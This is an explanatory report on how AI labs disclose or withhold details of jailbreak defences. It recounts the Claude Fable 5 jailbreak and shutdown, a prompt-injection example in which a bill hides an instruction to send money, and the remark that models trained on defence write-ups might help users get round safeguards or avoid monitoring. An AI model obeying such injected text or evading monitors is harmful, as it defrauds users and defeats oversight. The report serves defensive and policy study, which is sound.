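Labs also reveal secrets by accident. On 30 March 2026, Anthropic released a new version of Claude Code, its programming tool, with a file that let anyone reconstruct the source code. According to *Inside Claude Code*, this exposed more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic withdrew the release promptly, but people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times. The company blamed human error in packaging the software and said no customer data had been exposed.

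The code contained a defence that Anthropic had not announced. It inserted fake tools to spoil the data of competitors trying to copy the model, according to alex000kim (2026), a programmer who read the code and reported on it the next day. This kind of defence depends unusually heavily on secrecy, because a competitor who knows about the fake tools can try to remove them from the data. The programmer counted this as Anthropic's second accidental exposure in a week. Claude Code runs on customers' computers, so it is easier to expose than a classifier that stays on the lab's servers. Even so, a lab should know in advance which of its defences would stop working if they were exposed.

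Published defences may also reach attackers through AI training data, which, as Rando and colleagues note, can include almost the entire internet. A later model trained on a description of a defence might help a user get around it, or use the knowledge to avoid being monitored.

### Defences that still work when attackers know about them

Secrecy matters a great deal to a learned filter because the filter has to recognise harmful text, and people can phrase the same request in countless ways. The filter will misjudge some of these phrasings, and an attacker who knows how it works can find them sooner. According to Cakar, Carlini joked to the Harvard class about how low machine learning's standard for security is. He said a defence counts as secure if the attack fails half the time, whereas cryptographers consider a cipher broken if an attack needs 2^127 steps instead of 2^128, even though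 neither is feasible.

A limit on what a system may do can block an attack without detecting it. Suppose someone asks an agent to pay an £80 electricity bill. Before the agent opens the bill, the software around it permits one payment of up to £80, to the electricity company only. If a criminal has hidden an instruction in the bill to send £500 to another account, a filter would have to detect that instruction among the ordinary text. The payment limit works even if the filter misses the instruction and the model follows it, because the software will refuse the transfer. The criminal can't change the rule, even after reading it in full.

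Progent limits an agent's actions in this way, and it was the only one of the five strong defences that did not weaken in the test by Ma and colleagues. Carlini described a related design to the class, in which one model reads documents that may contain hidden instructions but cannot act on them, and another model can act but never sees the documents.

These limits work only if the software can determine what the user wants. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user asked the agent to do whatever a document said instead of naming an action. If someone tells an agent to "deal with this letter", the letter determines which actions are proper, and a strict rule may block what the user wanted. The software around the agent can also have ordinary programming errors, which outsiders might find and report if its design were public.

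A guest speaker at the same course explained that a lab can protect its model's weights with a similarly simple limit on how much data leaves its network, whatever the data contain. If the weights take up two terabytes and the network lets out one megabyte a second, a thief needs at least 23 days to copy them. Knowing the limit does not make the copying any faster. A scanner that looked for the weights would be easier to defeat, because a thief who knew about it could disguise them.

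Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. Carlini was most optimistic about differential privacy, which prevents a model from revealing too much about any one example in its training data. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ by a single example, and let A be a training method that includes some randomness. The method is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

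P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, including a particular patient's record can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. This limit holds even if an attacker knows the training method and has the finished weights. If a lab only blocks one known trick for extracting training data, the model still contains the data and somebody may find another trick. The guarantee makes training slower and the model less useful, and Carlini said that labs were not yet using it in this form.

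None of these measures can replace a filter such as Heron. An agent can't send money without permission, but a model can do harm just by explaining how to write malicious software. A lab can limit who may ask, as Anthropic does with Mythos, and can safely publish that rule. For everyone else, the lab still has to judge the text of each request and answer. It has good reason to hide the cases its filter gets wrong until it has fixed them.

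## June and July 2026: a jailbreak report takes Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and the US government heard about it before Anthropic had fixed it. Anthropic had released the model on Tuesday 9 June, and by Friday night nobody could use it.

### From launch to shutdown

Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Its launch post named the subjects that Fable's classifiers covered and warned that Anthropic probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks altogether. The company hoped to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time. A bug bounty, which invites outsiders to look for flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. About 100,000 attempts had produced two jailbreaks for particular tasks, according to SC Media.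 The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards a universal one in a short trial.

Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, ran its own tests. Its researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's best models, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI*. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

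Accounts differ on whether Amazon went to Anthropic first. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. According to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026), Amazon reported the problem to the Commerce Department instead. Amazon's spokesperson would not discuss the details.

The two sides also give different accounts of Friday. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further explanation. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without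 government approval, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m. The US government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model.

### How serious was it?

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All of the models tested, at least eight including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration of an exploit.

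Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and agreed. She thought Fable had done ordinary defensive work, and that any attempt to stop that work "would only weaken the model for defense", as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models of this class were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws.

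The government explained itself mostly through unnamed officials. One told Axios that other labs' models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set. A person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had paused access or fixed the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes a stronger argument for the government's side. Anthropic had decided the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if people could easily get past the safeguards, Fable might be too dangerous as well.

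Anthropic's comparison shows only that weaker models could match what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable. The technique may be able to produce more than their test showed. Weaker models would naturally do well on minor flaws that were already known. Finding out whether the technique also unlocked Fable's rarer abilities would have required testing it on much harder targets. Anthropic stated that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but described no such test.

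Later events favour Anthropic's account. In September it released Fable 5.1, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes as having adjusted safety interventions. One adjustment let anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 had often blocked. Anthropic's Opus 5 also allowed this by then, so the change may partly reflect how fast other models were catching up.

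### The return, and what Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks ended on Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available to the public again the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the classifier before the controls were lifted. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, weakness in the original safeguards does not explain the shutdown well. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to powerful models and their safeguards,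 to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

The new classifier blocked more harmless requests from programmers, as Moussouris had feared. Anthropic could spare some defenders this problem by giving them a different version of the model. In October it expanded a programme that lets vetted security professionals use its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

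Anthropic published a good deal about its defences during these weeks, though it left out most operating details.

| Date | What Anthropic made public | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, launch | The subjects the classifiers covered, the older model that would answer blocked requests, test results, the 30-day storage of customers' data | The classifiers' thresholds and weights |
| 12 June, suspension | Its view of the jailbreak's severity, and a brief outline of the technique | Amazon's report |
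| 30 June, controls lifted | Which other models matched Fable's results, how often the new classifier blocked the technique, how the safety margin worked | How many attempts it had tested, and how many more harmless requests the classifier blocked |
| Early July | Lists of what the classifiers should block and allow, a draft severity scale | The exact width of the safety margin |

Anthropic had also planned not to tell users when Fable was limiting its help with developing frontier models, but it dropped the plan after complaints, the Center for AI Safety reported.

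### Would more or less disclosure have changed the outcome?

Nobody can test this, but Anthropic probably would not have prevented the shutdown by saying less about its safeguards. Moussouris described the technique as simple, and none of the published accounts suggests that Amazon's researchers needed to read about Fable's classifiers to find it. If Anthropic had not warned at launch that people would find jailbreaks, this one might have looked even worse.

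Anthropic might have helped itself a little by saying more in public. In July it published lists that separate dangerous requests from those it blocks only as a precaution. If officials had seen these lists in June, they could have asked which kind Amazon's technique had got through. But they had other reasons to distrust the company. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. Anthropic had also angered officials by adding about 50 organisations to an approved list of those that could use Mythos. The administration suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China.

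Private disclosure would probably have made more difference. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times, and a source close to the company said the government did not object. But Anthropic and the government had not agreed how to judge a jailbreak or how long the company would have to fix one. The government's letter did not specify its concern, so Anthropic had to work out which report had caused the order. If officials had shared the evidence and allowed a few days for tests, the two sides could have compared Fable with other models before the shutdown instead of during it.

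### Disclosing a flaw and disclosing a defence

Amazon told officials about a flaw, whereas Anthropic's posts mainly described defences. Suppose Heron, the invented classifier, misses harmful requests written as recipes. An attacker who reads about this flaw can exploit it the same afternoon, and the attack will keep working until the lab retrains Heron. A paper explaining that Heron reads answers as well as requests contains no working attack, but it helps attackers for as long as the lab keeps that design.

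When a lab announces a fix, it can reveal both an attack that used to work and what the defence now looks for. If the lab says that Heron now recognises recipes, readers can try recipes on other labs' models. They can also try to disguise recipes so that Heron misses them. Software companies have a similar problem. As Anthropic acknowledges, attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw by studying the patch.

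Users of a served model can notice which requests it has started to block, even though there is no patch to download. This is easy with Fable because users get a notice when an older model has taken over. Anthropic also warned that the new classifier would interrupt routine coding and debugging more often, which gave readers a rough idea of where the flaw had been.

The announcement probably didn't help attackers much. Anthropic had outlined the technique on the night of the shutdown, and Moussouris had described it in a blog post by 15 June. Fable was offline, so nobody could use the information against it before the fix was ready. Labs rarely have that advantage, because they usually have to repair a model while people are using it. Anthropic could have given the details only to CAISI, but programmers would have had no explanation for the extra interruptions.

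### Scales for severity

According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Anthropic modelled its proposed scale for jailbreaks on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to score software flaws. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners helped with the draft, which covers only cybersecurity. CNAS, a Washington think tank, had proposed a different scale a few days earlier in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), and the two proposals overlap.

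| What it measures | Anthropic and partners | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Unlocks, which also covers how dangerous the material is |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Whether it works in one exchange, a long conversation or an extended task | No separate measure | Depth |
| How much effort it takes to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate measure |
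| How easily other people can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

In Anthropic's draft, the four scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if the formula's result seems too low for the danger, for example because the lab has no quick fix, but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

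By Anthropic's account, other models could do everything in Amazon's report, so the Fable jailbreak added no capability and would have been level 0 under that rule. An official who believed that the technique gave access to Mythos's abilities would have scored it much higher. A scale agreed in advance would have shown both sides what to test, though it would not have settled the disagreement. Anthropic did not say in the draft who decides when a lab and a government reach different scores.

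The comparison with existing tools also causes difficulties. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is sensible for a single well-known flaw, but if several labs release models with equally weak safeguards, each lab can cite the others' models to give its own jailbreaks a low score, even though attackers have gained a great deal from all of them together.

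The discoverability score is lowest for a confidential jailbreak and highest for a public one. This makes sense because a public jailbreak is more dangerous, but it also lets a lab keep the official severity down by keeping researchers quiet, and only the lab and the researchers would know.

By early December 2026 no scale appears to have become an industry standard. Other organisations have started to rate whole models instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched on 1 December, measures how well models refuse harmful requests, including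 disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones. These ratings help customers choose a model, but an official could not use them to judge how urgently to act on a report like Amazon's.

### Where to report a jailbreak

Amazon's chief executive could phone the Treasury Secretary, but an independent researcher who finds a jailbreak may have nobody to tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the researcher's problem in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an essay for the publication AI Frontiers. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, about a universal jailbreak. He included evidence that the model had given instructions for making a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

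Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them to disclose a jailbreak without its consent, even after it has fixed the problem. It is also unclear whether they may warn another lab whose model has the same weakness. The lab grades each report itself, using criteria that researchers cannot see, and has an obvious reason to grade low.

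After the shutdown, Anthropic set up a more open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing an agreement, tell other affected labs, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, but reports are unpaid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure led Anthropic to open it, because the company's channel for weapons-related jailbreaks stayed closed even though the danger there is at least as great.

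They want every lab to accept reports year-round, publish its grading criteria and have an independent expert hear appeals. Confidentiality agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set time has passed. They could tell governments and other affected labs at any time. Labs would exchange jailbreaks and ways to block them.

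For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which handles software flaws. It would grade each jailbreak, warn all the affected labs and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the labs time to respond before the researcher published. It would also publish how long each lab took to respond. In July 2026 researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center, though labs must choose to act on the reports. CNAS instead proposes that CAISI and the NSA receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the jailbreaks on several labs' models and decide what to make public.

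Google rejects a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because it thinks fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Each may be right about some jailbreaks. Coordinated disclosure, the long-standing practice of telling the company before the public, works best when the company can finish the repair before the publication deadline. If a lab has blocked only the reported wording, even a general description of the jailbreak could help attackers find a variant that still works.

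A clearing house would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which criminals and foreign intelligence agencies would want to steal. It could reduce the risk by deleting the full prompts once labs had fixed the problem, but it would need to keep them until then to check the fix. After June, labs may also have more reason to resist terms that let researchers contact officials freely, because a researcher's report to a government could now lead to a product being taken offline.

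For the same reason, a clearing house might not have kept Fable online. Even if Amazon had sent its report there, Jassy could still have told Bessent about it. Officials would have had to agree beforehand to wait for the clearing house's assessment, or at least to give Anthropic more than 90 minutes.

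## 2025 and 2026: what the law makes labs disclose and what they share privately

When US officials forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026, no US law required Anthropic to show them how its safeguards worked. California and the European Union already required large AI developers to disclose some of their safety work, and New York had passed a similar law. But a lab can satisfy all three laws without publishing a defence in enough detail for anyone to copy it. A few large companies share more detailed knowledge privately with each other and with governments and auditors.

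### What California requires

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each company must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it applies safeguards, uses outside testers and protects unreleased weights. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how outside evaluators were involved. It can include these summaries in a system card.

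California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets the company redact what it publishes when this is "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets", its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

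SB 53 does not require the company to send that full text to anyone. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and would presumably have to demand the text as part of a case. The company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services separate summaries of the risks from its internal use of its own models, normally every three months. Only officials with a specific need may read these summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

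A lab can withhold part of a defence for purely commercial reasons, because trade secrets are a separate ground for redaction. It has to give its reason, so readers might learn whether a redaction protects the public or the lab's revenue. Often it will protect both, and the law does not require the lab to say which mattered more.

The power to redact may matter less than how little detail the law requires. The lab that built Heron, the invented classifier, could write that a separate model reads requests and answers, that outsiders tried to get past it, and roughly how well they did. It would not have to mention the 5,000-word limit, so it would not need to redact it. It could probably also omit Heron's weakness in Welsh, as long as the omission did not make its account materially misleading. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable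 statements made in good faith.

The law also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. It covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it probably excludes a break-in that a criminal directs step by step. Many of the filters that labs run every day protect against smaller crimes.

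Labs must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a jailbreak generally counts as one only if it leads to catastrophic harm. Amazon's technique for getting past Fable's safeguards harmed nobody, so Anthropic would not have had to report it under this rule.

SB 53 gives some protection against a lab that hides a broken defence. A company may not use a contract to stop safety staff from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. An engineer who knew that a secret filter for weapons content hardly worked could therefore report it without publishing anything an attacker could use.

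### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the act allows "necessary" redactions on nearly the same grounds as California's law, and that large developers must send summaries of internal risks to the state's Department of Financial Services every three months unless the department agrees to another schedule.

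That department can write further rules, which could in principle require more disclosure about safeguards than the statute does, so New York's law is less predictable than California's. A federal challenge could also weaken either state's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that in December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a light national standard.

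European law requires labs to disclose less to the public but much more to the regulator. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

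Under the safety chapter, a company gives an unredacted safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Each report describes the model's safeguards and their limitations. The company publishes only summaries, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective if published.

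The Act requires officials to protect "confidential business information or trade secrets", including source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that did not sign the code has to satisfy the Act in some other way.

| Law | In force in December 2026? | What the public gets | What a lab may leave out | Who sees more |
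|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Trade secrets, and details whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The Office of Emergency Services gets summaries of internal risks, but nobody automatically gets the unredacted documents |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same | The Department of Financial Services gets similar summaries |
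| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The AI Office gets the unredacted framework and model reports from companies that signed |

A regulator in Brussels can therefore learn about a weakness in a Californian company's model that a regulator in Sacramento cannot. Neither can easily pass on what it learns to other labs. If Heron's developer told the AI Office that Heron performed badly in Welsh, officials could press the developer to fix the problem, but a rival with the same weakness might never hear of it.

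### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

The US government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that confirms the controls work, an independent outside auditor who assesses them, and a committee of independent directors that receives all the reports.

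The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed to some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

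All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord concerns whether companies' defences work. None of its four layers calls for a company to publish its methods or share them with a rival. The auditor's findings go to the company's own directors, so the public may learn that a lab has hired an auditor but not what the auditor found. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could exchange methods at these meetings, but the accord doesn't commit them to it.

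President Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not. Signatories promised to provide ways to shut systems down, allow outside testing "where appropriate", and share alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

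Other companies might learn from an incident alert which attack to expect. But neither agreement commits a signatory to disclosing how its safeguards work, to the public or to anyone else, so a company could stop publishing papers about defences without breaking either one.

### What members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange

The largest US labs can already share warnings privately through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies founded in 2023. It works much like the threat-sharing centres that banks set up in the 1990s. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed an agreement that lets them share sensitive information about frontier models, after spending about a year working out its scope and legal protections.

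The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members can share: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways to corrupt training data; threats, meaning who is trying to break into or manipulate a model and how; and signs that a model has gained a dangerous ability, such as helping with a biological weapon. Participation is voluntary, and only members receive the information.

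A lab can therefore warn the other members about a jailbreak before publishing a paper on it, which gives them time to prepare. The Forum has similarly arranged for researchers at other member companies to be notified about jailbreaks that Anthropic published.

The agreement is mainly about attacks and dangerous abilities. Defences are not one of its three categories, so a lab could take full part while keeping its best filter to itself. Members do share some knowledge of defences, however. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, mentions "enhanced safety protocols" and collections of jailbreaks among the things members had shared. Members had also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should answer biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve good or bad purposes, and to build data sets for testing those answers.

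The Forum reports that the exchanges have helped members improve their models' safety and security, but it is hard to tell how well they work because it gives no count of warnings, no response times and no example of an attack that a warning stopped. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since describing a stopped attack could help the next attacker. But publishing a yearly count of warnings and the average time taken to fix the problems they identified would reveal very little.

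The outside evidence is not very encouraging. Google had belonged to the Forum for three years when FAR.AI cheaply jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood its attacks. Google may have received everything it needed from the Forum but decided that stronger filters would cost too much or annoy too many customers. Either way, membership had not given Google defences as strong as those of fellow members Anthropic and OpenAI.

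A participant in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, pointed out that the full agreement is also not public. Outsiders therefore cannot see whether a member has to act on a warning or what happens if it leaks one. The same participant thought private channels could still be valuable, because a company's lawyers and press officers might let researchers share results with other labs that they would never approve for publication.

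That seems right for embarrassing results, such as a safeguard that failed a test. But other members cannot fully replace outside critics. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all described systems in which a first check that uses little compute decides what a more compute-intensive model reads, so their engineers may overlook the same kinds of mistake. The academics who broke one published defence after another from 2017 onwards had no stake in any of the designs.

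The Forum leaves out most of the people who might use or improve a defence. SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord but are not members. Mistral, the Chinese labs, small start-ups and universities are not members either. A five-person company that adapts an open model to answer medical questions could benefit greatly from a list of current jailbreaks, but has no right to see one. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, so academics and small developers may wait longest.

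Size is one reason for caution. If each member independently has a 3 per cent chance of leaking a shared method in a year, the chance that at least one of n members leaks it is

1 − (1 − 0.03)ⁿ,

which is about 17 per cent for six members and 60 per cent for 30. A warning that is useful for only a month is much safer to share widely. If the same risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance of a leak during that month is about 1.5 per cent with six members and 7 per cent with 30. The Forum could therefore admit many more companies to its jailbreak warnings than to discussions of how members build their filters.

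### Keeping distillation defences from suspected copiers

Sharing among rivals is more complicated when one of them is the attacker. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Labs routinely distil their own models, but US labs object when a competitor distils them at scale and against their terms of service.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy customer might have. To catch a campaign like this, a lab has to notice that thousands of ordinary-looking accounts belong together. They might share a payment method, be used in turn to stay under a limit, or send questions built on the same template.

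A copier who knows which of these signs a lab looks for can easily change them by using different cards or rewording the template, so publishing a list of the signs could ruin the defence within days. Anthropic described its measures in general terms, mentioning classifiers that detect patterns typical of copying, and said it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities.

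Other US labs have a strong reason to want those indicators, because a copier whom Anthropic blocks can open accounts with Google or OpenAI the next day and may well use the same cards and template. In April 2026 the three companies began to share detection methods and information about violations through the Forum, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, an article about AI suppliers that relays Bloomberg's reporting. So direct competitors will share even operating details when they expect to face the same opponent.

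In June, Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, gave a committee of the US House of Representatives two security reasons for stopping distillation (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He argued that foreign rivals could use distillation to build stronger AI, which hackers working for their governments could turn against the United States. He also warned that a distilled model has much of the original's ability but not its safeguards, so anyone can misuse it if its developer releases it openly.

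The second argument holds for separate safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers stay on Anthropic's servers, so a model trained on Claude's answers does not include them. But copying also takes customers from the original developer, so the Forum's members would have a commercial reason to stop it even if every copy were safe. Because commercial and security reasons both favour secrecy here, a lab's silence is little evidence of which it cares about more.

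Secret detection can also harm innocent users. A university group that sends a model 50,000 questions from a template to measure its political bias may look much like a copier. If the lab blocks the group without explanation, the researchers cannot tell what to change. The lab could reduce this problem by letting researchers register large studies in advance, which would reveal nothing about how it finds copiers.

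A lab can hide how it detects copying and still publish how it stops misuse. Suppose Heron's developer believes a foreign competitor is distilling its model. The developer has good reason to share the signs of linked accounts only with a small group of labs. It has much less reason to hide Heron's design, because a competitor that built its own Heron would make its model harder for criminals to misuse, including criminals who attack the developer's country. The developers most likely to release a capable model with weak safeguards are outside the Forum's channel, so a public paper can reach them when the channel cannot, although they might ignore it.

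### Antitrust law

Companies that share defences have to be careful not to break antitrust law by sharing too much. The antitrust agencies' 2014 reassurance covered technical warnings about threats. US law still forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, which might include an agreement about what to sell or when.

The difference between sharing a defence technique and agreeing how strictly to apply it can be small in practice. If Heron's developer explains the classifier's training to a rival, and the rival decides on its own whether to build one, customers lose nothing. If the two also agree to block the same share of borderline requests, neither can attract customers by blocking fewer, and an engineer with a harmless question has no less restrictive option between them. The carmakers' 1969 decree on emission controls, in its later form, drew a similar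 line between joint research and agreements to delay installing them.

Labs worry about where that line falls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman said OpenAI's safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press (2026) reported the suit in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

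The lawsuit is about the pace of development, not jailbreaks or filters. Slowing development would give customers fewer or later products, but warning another company about a jailbreak does not, so the suit is weak evidence that the Forum's exchanges are illegal. It may still discourage them, because a company's lawyers can cancel a meeting far more easily than they can defend it in court, and a discussion of filters can drift into when each company plans to release its next model.

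In June, Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

Guidance is a more cautious choice than an exemption from Congress, which, if drafted too broadly, could protect companies that agreed to hold back a cheaper product and called it a safety measure. But guidance only describes what regulators intend to do. Private customers could still sue, as the subscribers did, so a lab worried about lawsuits might go on sharing less than the law allows. Congress wrote its 2015 exemption for cybersecurity information with attacks on computer systems in mind. It isn't obvious that the exemption would cover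 a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, since that doesn't involve breaking into anything.

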